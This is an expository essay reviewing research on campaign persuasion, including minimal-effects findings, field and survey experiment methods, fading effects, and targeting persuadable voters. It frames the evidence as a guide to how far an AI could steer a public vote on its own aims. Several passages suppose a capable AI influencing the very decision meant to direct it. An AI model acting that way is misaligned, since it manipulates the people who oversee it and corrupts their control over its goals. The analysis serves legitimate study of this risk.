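# Swing voters, small campaign effects and whether an AI could steer a vote

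## What it means to steer a vote

To steer a vote is to change what a group decides by persuading voters, without tampering with the count. Political scientists have studied how often this succeeds since the 1940s, mainly in elections. It now matters to artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because some researchers want AI systems to take their aims from a fair collective decision. At present a small number of people make most of the important choices in an AI system's design. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object that so few people should not decide alone on a technology that affects so many. They propose that everyone affected, including the general public, should have a say at each stage, from whether to build a system for a given use to the principles that constrain its answers once it is running. They draw on social choice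 theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. They write an AI system as a function, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the output. For any fixed X, f is a kind of voting rule and can be tested like one. For example, if every stakeholder prefers one available output to another, f should never return the less preferred one. A rule that always returns voter 1's favourite is a dictatorship, and they suggest that a system with no channel for public input may be even more extreme. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, had earlier argued on grounds of human agency that humanity should choose the target of the most powerful systems, because that choice in effect decides humanity's future.

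This formula takes people's preferences as given, but an AI that talks with the stakeholders could change P₁ to Pₙ before the rule combines them. The rule would still pass every test of fairness, but its result would reflect whatever the AI had talked people into. There is also no obvious neutral baseline for measuring the AI's influence. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, hold that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they form them, and that no collective will exists apart from the procedure used to find it. They welcome AI summaries of public opinion as an aid to reflection but warn against making them binding. If Revel and Pénigaud are right, researchers cannot measure steering as the distance between a result and what the public "really" wanted, but they can compare the decisions people reach with and without a given influence.

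A *value source* is the person or group whose decisions set what an AI should aim at. A value source that is one person is a *single principal*. *Steerability* is how far an influencer can change a value source's decision with a given amount of effort. The definition holds effort fixed because enough money and time might move almost anyone.

Elections are the best-measured case of mass influence. Officials publish the count, similar contests recur for decades, and campaigns spend heavily to change the result, sometimes with researchers choosing at random whom they contact. But elections are an imperfect guide to a vote on an AI's aims, which might lack three things an election usually has: a short list of options, two sides with comparable resources, and a *party cue* (the party label on the ballot, which tells most voters how to choose without further information).

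### From a message to a result

A message can fail at several points before it changes an outcome. The political scientist John Zaller built his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* around the difference between receiving a message, which means encountering and understanding it, and accepting it. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller traces this idea to work by McGuire in 1968. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote two of the book's axioms. The first is that the more engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. The second is that people resist arguments that clash with their predispositions, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the clash. Attentive voters therefore receive many messages but reject most of those from the other side, while inattentive voters might be easier to persuade but receive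 few.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply Zaller's two steps to AI, and complain that almost all earlier work on AI persuasion had measured only the acceptance step. They also measured how much of an effect remained some weeks later. Put together, these steps give a simple account of how far a campaign moves a vote:

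shift in vote share = reach × acceptance × persistence − whatever opponents win back

*Reach* is the share of voters who receive the message. *Acceptance* is the average change in vote choice among those who receive it. *Persistence* is the share of that change that remains when people vote. In a two-way race, each voter who switches takes one vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the gap closes by two votes. A shift therefore reverses the result when it exceeds half the margin.

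Take an invented town where 10,000 people vote and candidate A leads candidate B by 5,200 to 4,800. The margin is 4 points, so B needs at least 201 of A's voters, just over 2% of the total, to switch. Suppose B's message wins over a net 10 in every 100 people who receive it, and half of that change lasts until election day.

| Voters B reaches | Switch at first | Still switched on the day | A wins back | Result |
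| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 300 | 150 | 0 | A wins, 5,050 to 4,950 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 250 | 0 | B wins, 5,050 to 4,950 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 250 | 60 | A wins, 5,010 to 4,990 |

Because the terms multiply, a very persuasive message that few people receive can matter less than a weak one that everyone receives. Chen and colleagues found this with chatbots. In one of their experiments, a short conversation raised support for a policy on college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later, a persistence of roughly 0.4. A three-minute video of a teacher did about as well. But when they advertised such a conversation on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message. If the lasting effect were 5 points for those 73, the advertisement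 would have changed about four minds per 10,000 people who saw it.

Acceptance in the formula has to be measured among the people a campaign reaches, because Zaller's axioms give a reason to expect them to differ from everyone else. It also has to concern votes. The tuition experiment measured a policy opinion, and Zaller cites research by Gabriel Lenz in which party supporters adopted their leaders' positions on issues but gave those positions little weight when choosing whom to support. A 5-point change in a policy view may therefore shift the vote by much less than 5 points.

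### Swing, persuadable and pivotal voters

A *swing voter* is one not firmly attached to either side, but campaign contact may still have no effect on that voter. Someone torn between two candidates may throw away every leaflet and decide on the way to the polling station. A *persuadable voter* is one whose choice would change if a campaign made contact, whether or not that voter looks undecided. A lifelong party supporter may be persuadable if she has not yet heard where her candidate stands on the one issue she cares about. No one can observe persuadability directly, because the same person cannot vote in the same election both with and without the contact. Researchers have to estimate it for groups, and the estimates matter for *microtargeting*, which means using data about individuals to choose a message or its recipients.

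A *pivotal voter* is one whose switch would change the result, given how everyone else votes and regardless of the voter's state of mind. Nobody in the invented town is pivotal, because A would still win if any one voter switched. One person's switch can matter only when the margin is one or two votes. A campaign that wants to reverse a result needs enough persuadable voters to cover half the margin, and many of them may not be swing voters. With a single principal, persuading that person is the same as winning, because their choice is the result.

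### How researchers measure the effect

To measure a campaign's effect, researchers randomize who receives its message. Simply comparing people who saw the campaign with people who did not can mislead, because people who follow politics differ from those who ignore it. In a *field experiment*, researchers randomize who gets the message among people in their ordinary setting, such as voters during a real campaign. In a *survey experiment*, they randomize which paid participants see a message and then question them, usually immediately afterward.

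Field experiments have to cope with people who never get the message. Suppose researchers draw 2,000 voters from a list and assign a random half of them a visit from a canvasser. The canvassers find 250 of the 1,000 at home. Afterwards 51 percent of the assigned half support the candidate, against 50 percent of the other half. The *intention-to-treat effect*, the average effect of being assigned the message, counting those who never received it, is 1 point. If the assignment did nothing to the 750 who were out, the whole difference must come from the quarter who opened the door, and dividing 1 point by 0.25 gives 4 points. This is the *complier average causal effect*, the estimated effect on those who receive the message because of their assignment. (A real trial would need far more than 2,000 people to tell a 1-point difference from chance.)

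In the formula, the 4 points are acceptance, and the 1 point is acceptance multiplied by reach within the assigned group. If the researchers measure the choice at the election, both figures already include persistence. The two measures are easy to confuse, and doing so can make a campaign look several times stronger or weaker than it was.

Survey experiments avoid the problem of reach, since everybody assigned a message sees it. They are cheap and precise, but they tend to exaggerate effects. Chen and colleagues told their participants to watch the video carefully, which no broadcaster can do. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive if it ran as an online advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was about 14 percent, and answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Given that range, survey experiments are a poor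 guide to the size of an effect in a real campaign, though they can still show which of two messages works better under the same conditions.

### The minimal-effects thesis

The *minimal-effects thesis* is the claim that campaign communication changes few people's vote choices. It came out of a study of the 1940 presidential election in Erie County, Ohio. *Erie County Study, 1940* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 1984), the archived release of the data, describes a core panel of 600 people whom interviewers questioned every month from May to November. *The Great Divide* (Mutz, 2012) reports that only 8 percent changed their minds in that time, and that those few had paid very little attention to political media. It was therefore hard to credit the campaign with changing their minds. Mutz finds the same pattern in later elections. In 2008, for example, between 70 and 80 percent of partisans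 knew their choice well before the general election campaign began. She grants that 8 percent is still more than enough to decide a close race.

Joseph Klapper, who had worked with Lazarsfeld's group at Columbia University, turned such findings into general rules. In *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, Klapper (1957) reported that reinforcement, or constancy of opinion, was about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, and nine times as common in a study of voters in Elmira in 1948. He thought this was because people choose which messages to hear, interpret them to fit what they already believe, and forget what does not fit. They also belong to groups that share their opinions and discourage members from abandoning them. In his view, the media can produce change when these influences are absent or themselves favour change. By then head of social research at the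 broadcaster CBS, Klapper (1963) summed up the field's answer to the public in *Mass Communication Research* by saying that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover".

The sociologist Todd Gitlin argued in 1978 that the Columbia data only partly supported the conclusion (recounted in Bennett and Iyengar 2008). Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, blamed poor measurement for the small effects researchers had found. He used interviews with 758 Americans in February, June and September 1980 and estimated that about 40 percent of the variation in most of their political perceptions was random noise. After he corrected for it, regular viewers of television news differed from non-viewers by an average of 3 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the type of opinion, and standard methods had missed as much as half of some effects. The correction also made opinions look far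 more settled. Only a little more than a third of the information behind September's opinions had arrived since February, so a study confined to the campaign season starts after most of the persuasion has happened. His individual estimates were imprecise, with more than half of the media effects smaller than their standard errors. Mutz doubts that noise alone could hide persuasion, because surveys with equally unreliable questions do detect that people learn facts from the media.

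The most important objection for steering is that opposing campaigns cancel out. Bartels found this in the 1980 election, where media effects of similar size for Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan barely changed the outcome. Zaller's earlier *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991) extended the receive-and-accept model to citizens who hear two opposing flows of messages. According to Mutz, Zaller holds that each side persuades a great many people, the other side wins them back, and a candidate who stopped advertising would lose in a landslide. Zaller looked for evidence in races for the House of Representatives where one candidate far outspent the other. Mutz doubts that such races prove much, because the candidate with more money is usually already the more popular one, and in obscure contests name recognition alone can win a vote.

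Klapper's and Zaller's accounts both predict that votes will barely move in an evenly matched contest. They differ when one side has no effective opponent, which is the case to worry about if a capable AI tries to influence the vote it is supposed to obey. Klapper's account predicts that most voters would still keep their earlier beliefs, while in Zaller's the last term in the formula drops to zero and the shift could be very large. Surveys of whole campaigns cannot easily distinguish between the two accounts. Better evidence comes from field experiments that give some voters extra contact from one side while the rest of the campaign continues.

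## How much campaign contact and advertising change votes

By 2017 political scientists had run dozens of experiments of this kind, but most were too small to be conclusive on their own. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 of them and added nine studies of their own. They concluded that campaign contact and advertising have no effect, on average, on whom Americans vote for in general elections, where the parties' nominees face each other. They also found contests in which campaigns changed votes, and some of those contests resemble a vote on an AI's aims more closely than a presidential race does.

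### Pooling the experiments

Kalla and Broockman started from a list of studies in an earlier article, circulated it on academic mailing lists and asked most of the studies' authors whether anything was missing. They included only studies whose designs could separate a campaign's effect from other differences between voters. Most were randomized trials of mail, phone calls, door-to-door canvassing, leaflets, television or online advertising. They used the complier average causal effect where they could, so their figures mostly describe the effect on voters who got the message. When researchers had emphasized an effect in a subgroup they had not named in advance, Kalla and Broockman used the average effect over everyone, since anyone who checks enough subgroups will find an effect in one by chance.

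Kalla and Broockman combined the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. Across 29 estimates of contact in the last two months before a general election, the average effect on vote share was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from -0.29 to 0.55. That is about one changed vote for every 800 voters contacted, and they put the most optimistic reading at one in 175. Misreporting in surveys does not explain the result, because the average effect was -0.02 points in experiments that randomized whole precincts and did not rely on what voters said. Selective publication is also an unlikely explanation, because it usually inflates effects and their search turned up at least five unpublished experiments that had shown no effect.

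But most of the precision comes from a single experiment. A meta-analysis weights each estimate by roughly 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate. A mail experiment that Alan Gerber published in 2004 found an effect of 0.01 points with a standard error of about 0.25, so its weight is about 16. The other 28 estimates have a combined weight of about 6. The figure of 0.13 is therefore mainly evidence about mail, and much weaker evidence about conversation, the form of contact closest to what an AI would use.

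### Conversations on the doorstep

Face-to-face contact raises turnout more than other methods do, so Kalla and Broockman expected it to persuade best as well. But the eight earlier studies of personal contact close to a general election found an average effect of -2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is too imprecise to be very useful. Some of the individual estimates were very rough. In one study, the campaign recorded reaching only about a tenth of the voters its canvassers tried to visit. Kalla and Broockman thought this was an undercount and assumed a fifth. They then divided the intention-to-treat effect of -6 points by 0.2 to get an estimated effect of -30 points on the voters reached, with an interval from -60 to just above zero.

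For better evidence they worked with Working America, a national canvassing organization, during two elections in 2015 and the general election of 2016. Its canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they currently favoured, and then described the candidates' records. In most of these studies the control group got a visit too:

1. The organization recruited voters by mail for an online survey. It asked dozens of questions on political, social and cultural topics, so that people would be less likely to connect the survey with the later visit.
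2. Canvassers knocked on the doors of people who had joined. Every conversation opened with the same words.
3. Once the right person had come to the door, the canvasser continued with either the persuasive script or a placebo script with different content.
4. The organization sent follow-up surveys only to people who had come to the door, and the researchers compared the two groups.

This design greatly improves precision. When canvassers find only a quarter of the voters at home, researchers running an ordinary trial divide the estimated effect by 0.25, which also multiplies the standard error by four. If they can identify the people at home in both groups and leave out the rest, the standard error only doubles. Kalla and Broockman calculate that earlier research on personal contact in competitive general elections had a total precision (the sum of 1/SE² over all studies) of 0.255, compared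 with 3.05 for their own studies.

The more precise experiments still found no clear effect. In those that measured support during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the pooled estimate was about -0.25 percentage points, with a standard error of 1 point. When Kalla and Broockman combined old and new studies of personal contact in the last two months of general elections, they estimated an effect of 0.58 points (-0.50 to 1.66). For mail, advertising and other impersonal contact, the estimate was 0.28 points (-0.27 to 0.83). Zero is a reasonable best guess for the effect of one conversation, but the interval for personal contact includes effects as large as 1.66 points, or one vote for every 60 conversations.

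Ruling out smaller effects would take enormous trials. Suppose an even two-way race, a true effect of half a point, and researchers who want an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The number of people they need in each group is

n = 2 × 0.25 × (2.8 / 0.005)² ≈ 157,000

where 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split choice, 0.005 is the effect, and 2.8 is the number of standard errors by which the effect must exceed zero. Surveying people beforehand helps a great deal. If earlier answers predict 80 percent of the variation in the final choice, about 31,000 people per group are enough. That is still far more than most field experiments can afford to interview.

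Working America's canvassers could not change people's choice between a Democrat and a Republican in the autumn of an election year, but they could evidently change other behaviour. Kalla and Broockman looked at other contests to test whether the group was simply bad at persuasion. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, its canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In North Carolina in 2016, they raised turnout by nearly 2 points, 43 percent more than the average canvass does.

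Another possibility is saturation. One more leaflet may do nothing for a voter who has already received a hundred, even if the hundred together had a large effect. Kalla and Broockman reply that doorstep conversations are too rare for saturation to be a problem, and they cite an election-day survey. Among the 4,728 respondents whom Working America had not canvassed, 24 percent remembered a personal contact from some campaign, while 92 percent remembered television advertising. But only 38 percent of the 718 people whom Working America had canvassed remembered any personal contact, so the true figure for the others may be well above 24 percent. Even if few voters receive too many visits, someone who has seen the advertisements for months may already have heard the canvasser's arguments, so saturation with the same content is still possible.

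The older objection that opposing campaigns cancel out has less force against experiments, because an opponent does not know which voters the researchers have assigned to the message and cannot answer it in that group alone. If the message had moved people, the treated group would have differed from the placebo group. Kalla and Broockman therefore argue for a strong version of the minimal-effects thesis, in which campaigns fail to persuade in the first place. The experiments support that conclusion for one additional contact in a race where both parties are already campaigning. They do not show what would happen if one side stopped, because voters in both groups still heard from both parties, so Zaller's prediction that the other side would then win in a landslide remains untested.

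### Votes without a party label

The strongest evidence that campaigns can change votes comes from contests where party labels don't distinguish the options. These include ballot measures, in which citizens vote on a law or policy, and primaries, in which a party's supporters choose its nominee. The table gives Kalla and Broockman's pooled results in percentage points of vote share.

| Type of contact | Estimates | Average effect | 95% interval |
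| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General election, last two months, earlier studies | 29 | 0.13 | -0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same period, personal contact, with the new studies | 25 | 0.58 | -0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 11 | 2.13 | -0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | 4 | -0.59 | -2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 7 | 4.51 | -1.40 to 10.42 |
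| Ballot measures | 23 | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Of the positive results, the one for ballot measures is the most reliable. Its 23 estimates come from only five papers, and 12 are from one experiment, in which Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton randomized which precincts received mail about a dozen measures. Ten of the 12 effects fell between 1.6 and 2.8 points, and two were near zero. Those ten are large for mail, which had almost no effect in general elections. All the ballot-measure experiments took place close to election day, so voters had little time to forget.

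Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear and significant too, but the confidence interval they report includes zero. Their average of 4.51 points combines a precise mail experiment, which found 1.4 points, with very noisy estimates as high as 42 points for a candidate who knocked on doors herself. Some campaigns clearly moved primary voters, and the Philadelphia experiment adds to that evidence, but the size of a typical effect is unknown.

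In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left leaflets about two other contests, one of them a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court. The conversations had no detectable effect on the presidential or Senate vote, but the leaflets raised support for the endorsed judge among the same voters by about 9 points, with a standard error of 4. Some people may have filled in the survey with the leaflet in front of them, so the lasting effect was probably smaller.

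Besides having no party label to go on, voters tend to know less about judges and ballot measures than about presidents, and they hear less from the other side. The experiments cannot separate these three causes, and a vote on what an AI should aim at could easily share all of them. For such a vote, 3.23 points is therefore a better starting point than 0.13, although it comes from ordinary American campaigns with ordinary leaflets.

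### Persuasion that fades

Campaigns can also move voters in a general election if they start early enough. The pooled early effect is 2.13 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Kalla and Broockman point to one study as the exception, and without it the average rises to 3.16 points, with an interval from 1.34 to 4.99. Removing a study after seeing its results is questionable, but the main difficulty for campaigns is that the early gains do not seem to last.

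Kalla and Broockman found four experiments that measured the same voters twice, and in three of them the campaign also repeated its message close to the election. The effects below are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near or after the election | Late contact, measured at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
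| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 (1.0) | -0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, governor | 5.4 (1.7) | -0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 (2.4) | -0.2 (3.0) | -0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, Washington legislature, 2015 | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not measured |

All four early effects are clearly positive, and all four later ones are close to zero. The television advertisements, which promoted Rick Perry for governor of Texas, lost their effect within a week. In the previous section's formula, acceptance was several points but persistence was close to zero. When the campaigns tried again in the autumn, acceptance had disappeared too.

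The overall pattern in the table is more convincing than any single row. In Washington the estimate fell from about 6 points to 2, but the standard error of the second figure is so large that the effect may not have fallen at all. In Philadelphia, Kalla and Broockman found an effect of 11 points a week after the canvass and 9 in the last week of the campaign. They present the effect as lasting, although the later estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The later surveys in both contests were too small to show whether primaries and general elections differ in how long persuasion lasts.

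Opinions about policy seem to last longer than preferences between candidates. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, ran three survey experiments on marijuana legalization and the breakup of large technology companies. They chose these issues because each had supporters and opponents in both parties. The first experiment had 7,393 participants, 4,526 of whom were still answering two weeks later. They read a short article in the style of MSNBC or Fox News, or one about grocery shopping. The other two experiments used pairs of articles and a video clip. Some effects were still detectable after about a week, while the estimates for others were too uncertain to tell.

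Earlier research that Baum and colleagues review is mixed on how long persuasion lasts. In one study an effect on opinion fell by about half over ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. In others, on campaign advertising, crime and climate change, most of the effect disappeared quickly. They suggest that persuasion fades fastest when people keep meeting information that contradicts it. This would explain why the effect of a message about a candidate does not last through an election campaign, and why the chatbot conversations about college tuition in the previous section had kept more than a third of their effect after a month. It would also mean that the effect of an influencer who could speak last, or without contradiction, would fade less than a party's does.

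### Loyalty or information

One explanation for why so few voters change their minds is that partisans are loyal and may dismiss anything that counts against their own candidate, however good the argument. Another is that voters do take new information into account, but by the autumn they already have so much that one more message hardly matters. Both explanations predict small effects in a general election, but they make different predictions about how voters would respond to something they did not already know.

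The informational account treats voters as approximately Bayesian, meaning that they combine new evidence with what they already believe in proportion to its strength. In a simple version, if a voter's existing knowledge of a candidate is worth as much as k messages, then one further message moves her belief by

1 / (k + 1) × (what the message implies − what she believed before)

A voter moves a fifth of the way towards a new message if her existing knowledge is worth 4 messages, and a hundredth of the way if it is worth 99. The party label alone may be worth a great many messages, because she can use it to predict how a candidate will probably vote on most issues. In a primary or a ballot measure, she can't rely on party labels to choose. This one formula can therefore explain why effects are larger in those contests and early in a campaign, and why the same message fails in October.

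Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested whether party loyalty or voters' existing knowledge of the candidates explains these small effects. They ran four survey experiments with 113,742 respondents and 291 messages during the 2020 presidential election. Party loyalty applied to both candidates, but voters knew more about Donald Trump, who had been president for almost four years, than about Joe Biden. Messages about Biden should therefore move people more than messages about Trump if existing knowledge matters, and by about the same amount if only loyalty does. The results supported a role for information alongside loyalty, according to *What the 2020 Election Can Teach Us About Influencing Voters* (2022), an article from Yale's Institution for Social and Policy Studies (ISPS).

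These are survey experiments, so they are better evidence of why effects differ than of how large the effects are in a campaign. Biden and Trump also differed in ways other than how well voters knew them. But if the informational account is even partly right, campaign effects are small partly because ordinary campaigns have little new to tell voters, so small effects do not show that voters are hard to persuade in general. A persuader with better information, or with a question that voters have never considered, could have a larger effect.

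### What one advertisement does

A typical congressional campaign spends almost half of its budget on television, but researchers have run very few field experiments on it. Most of the evidence about individual advertisements comes from surveys. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated an experiment in 29 weeks between March and November 2016. Each week they assigned a national sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch current presidential advertisements or one for car insurance. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

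Coppock, Hill and Vavreck also tested whether this small average concealed large effects that offset one another, as when an attack wins over independents but angers partisans. They found little sign of this. Attacks worked about as well as positive advertisements, and independents responded much as Democrats and Republicans did. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* later corrected eight of the paper's numbers but changed none of its conclusions. The tests for variation were not decisive, though. For vote choice, effects had an estimated spread of 2 points around an average of 0.7, and the probability of seeing that much variation by chance was 7 percent. This evidence makes large effects unlikely, but some advertisements may have worked two or three times as well as others.

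The experiments also show how a few published studies can mislead. Most of the 59 estimates were small and uncertain. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen one large positive effect on favourability and three negative effects. Theorists could then have proposed reasons why advertising seemed to work in late October and backfire in May.

Coppock and colleagues report one result that does not fit the theory that party labels block persuasion. Advertisements in the general election moved favourability 0.12 points more on the five-point scale than those in the primaries, though this too could have been chance. If voters are as hard to move in a presidential primary with famous candidates as in the general election, party labels cannot be the whole explanation. Voters' existing knowledge of the candidates would fit this result better.

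Campaigns have since run many more tests. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning organizations paid the technology company Swayable to test their videos before buying airtime. Participants watched either a campaign video or a public service announcement, for example about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for each candidate. Swayable's archive covers 617 advertisements in 146 experiments, and because it is complete, selective publication cannot distort the results. An advertisement raised support by an average of 2.3 points in the 2018 contests, none of which was for president. In 2020, the average was 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in other contests.

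The last figure is very close to the 0.7 points of 2016. The informational account also predicts this order, since people know presidential candidates best. The 2018 figure is the least reliable of the three because participants who had not seen a campaign video were more likely to skip the questions or answer that they had no opinion, which made the two groups less comparable.

In the same set of contests, an advertisement one standard deviation better than average won about 50 percent more support than the average one. But nobody could tell in advance which advertisements would do better. Tone, messenger, emotional appeal and the use of facts did not consistently predict success, and features that helped in 2018 did not help in 2020. A campaign that wants the best advertisement therefore has to test several, which favours campaigns that can afford more tests.

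All these figures describe people who watched a whole video and answered questions immediately afterward. Chen and colleagues asked experts how much of such an effect would survive in an online advertisement, and the median guess was 14 percent. If that held here, 0.8 points would shrink to about 0.1, close to Kalla and Broockman's average for contact in real campaigns. The survey and field experiment results may therefore be much closer than they seem.

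### How tiny effects add up

An effect can be too small for any experiment to detect and still matter if a campaign repeats it often enough. The political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared television advertising with election results and found that each advertisement persuades very few people, but many together can produce a meaningful number of votes, mostly by changing minds rather than raising turnout. Their estimates imply that a campaign spends about $200 on advertising for each additional vote. At that price, $5 million would add about 25,000 votes, though whether these change the result depends on the margin.

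This is compatible with the finding of zero. Suppose one viewing of an advertisement costs 2 cents. Then $200 pays for 10,000 viewings, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing a vote, an effect of 0.01 percentage points. By the formula given earlier, a simple trial of a single viewing would need about 390 million people in each group to detect this effect, more than live in the United States. Experiments will therefore not detect the effect of one such viewing, and researchers will correctly report zero as the nearest estimate they can make.

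The calculation assumes that each viewing adds as much as the one before, but there is little direct evidence for that. In one experiment that Baum and colleagues describe, a second partisan article polarized readers further, but by less than the first. In another, repetition added nothing. Baum and colleagues designed their own first experiment to measure accumulation as well as decay, but concluded that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of respondents, because the effect of a second message is a small difference between effects that are already small. It is not known whether a hundred messages do a hundred times as much as one or only twice as much.

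Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw concede that there are significant limits to what is known about how television advertising affects election results, as The New Republic reported in *Do Political Ads Even Work?*. Researchers lack a control group because no candidate will stop advertising for a study. In a close race, both sides usually buy a great deal of airtime, so the net gain depends on how much one side outspends the other. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, note that the state of the economy and whether the incumbent is running explain roughly two-thirds of the variation in presidential results. They consider sizable persuasive effects very unlikely. But their figure comes from elections in which both parties ran substantial campaigns, and it would look much the same whether campaigns had no effect or two strong campaigns had balanced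 each other.

The best answer to these doubts would be to randomize an entire campaign, as Kalla and Broockman recommend, for example by having a party draw lots for the districts where it campaigns. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, which studied an eight-month, $8.9 million social media advertising programme in 2020. The ads urged people in five battleground states to vote for Biden and against Trump. The 2 million people in the experiment were voters with moderate or low levels of political information whom the organizers considered persuadable. The researchers found no average effect on turnout, but the effect differed by about 0.7 points depending on a person's modelled support for Trump.

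Public records in the United States show who voted but not for whom, so in an experiment of this size, turnout is much cheaper to study than persuasion. The programme may have changed some votes without changing the number of people who voted. More recent work on digital campaigns still focuses on turnout. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that researchers who look only at averages can miss effects on the groups a campaign targets. A campaign that discourages its opponents from voting can change an election result without persuading anyone to switch sides.

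Researchers can measure vote choice without asking voters by randomizing which precincts receive a campaign's ads and comparing the official counts. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) did this with digital ads for Democrats that appeared more than 1.1 million times. The effect on the Democratic vote share was small, and the estimate was fairly precise. This is a stronger test than a survey because the result reflects whether the ads reached voters, whether voters accepted the message and whether any effect lasted until they voted. However, a million appearances is still a modest campaign by American standards.

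Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, where two parties dominate, most voters lean towards one of them, and campaigns spend unusually large sums. Voters elsewhere might be easier to move. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) ran the broadest test outside the country, reported in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*. They coordinated trials in several lower-income countries that gave voters nonpartisan information about their politicians' performance. They agreed on the joint analysis before seeing any data, and found no evidence overall that the information changed how people voted. So weak effects are not peculiar to American partisans. But the trials tested neutral facts rather than attempts to persuade, so they don't show how voters would respond to a persuader who can answer their objections.

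## Finding the voters who can be persuaded

A campaign's average effect can be zero even when some voters respond strongly. Suppose canvassers visit 1,000 people, and the visit wins over 30, drives away another 30 and has no effect on the remaining 940. The average effect is zero, but a campaign that could tell these people apart would visit only the 30 it could win over. Even without backlash, an average effect of half a point could mean that one voter in 200 changes sides and the others never do.

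Kalla and Broockman tested whether the effects of late contact in general elections differed across the 29 estimates and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.26). But their test compares the studies' average effects, so it would miss a small responsive minority present in every study. Steerability depends heavily on whether such minorities exist and can be found at a reasonable cost, because an influencer who contacts only persuadable voters can do much more with the same budget.

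### Undecided voters

Campaigns often start with people who say they are undecided. In its 2016 script for North Carolina, Working America told canvassers to make the full case for Hillary Clinton only to undecided voters. Trump supporters heard a brief endorsement and got a leaflet.

Kalla and Broockman could check something close to this because their surveys recorded who identified as an independent. Across 11 estimates from the Working America experiments, contact moved pure independents, who lean towards neither party, by an average of 4.3 points, with an interval from -5.4 to 14.0. When they added independents who lean towards a party, the average fell to -0.1 points (-5.2 to 5.0). Both intervals are wide enough to include useful effects, but these results give a campaign no good reason to target independents over other voters.

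An undecided voter may not be persuadable, either because they never take in the message or because they already know the arguments on both sides. Statistical models don't help campaigns tell these voters from persuadable ones. Campaigns often score each voter from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to support a candidate. A score of 50 could mean that the voter is torn or that the model has little data on them. A group of people who all score 50 might consist entirely of firm supporters, half on each side.

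### Targeting by experiment

A campaign looking for persuadable voters needs to know how much contact changes the choices of people of a given type, x:

τ(x) = support among people of type x with contact − support among people of type x without contact

A support score estimates only the second term. To estimate the difference, a campaign has to run an experiment:

1. It runs a placebo-controlled experiment, like Working America's, on a random sample of the voters it might contact.
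2. It estimates τ(x) separately for each group, for example by age, race or past voting.
3. It sends canvassers to the groups that moved in the right direction and stops contacting those that moved the other way.
4. It repeats the experiment within the chosen groups, using voters who were not in the first one.

The repeat matters because choosing the groups that did best also selects for luck. Suppose a campaign surveys 12,500 people in an evenly split race and sorts them into 20 groups of 625, with about 312 people in each half of a group. The standard error of the estimated effect in each group is √(2 × 0.25 / 312), or 4 percentage points. Even if the message's true effect is half a point in every group, the estimates will differ by chance, and the highest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high. The best-looking group will seem to have moved by about 0.5 + 1.87 × 4 =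 8 points. If the campaign sends all its canvassers there, it will gain half a vote per 100 conversations, the same as anywhere else.

In reality, groups probably differ a little. If their true effects vary around an average m with a standard deviation s, and both the effects and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best guess for any one group is

m + s² / (s² + SE²) × (estimate − m)

The noisier the experiment, the further the campaign should pull a surprising estimate back towards the average. The table applies this to the group with the highest estimate out of 20, and assumes the average true effect is half a point in every case.

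| People surveyed | Spread of true effects (s) | Standard error | Best group's estimate | Its true effect, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,500 | 0 | 4 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
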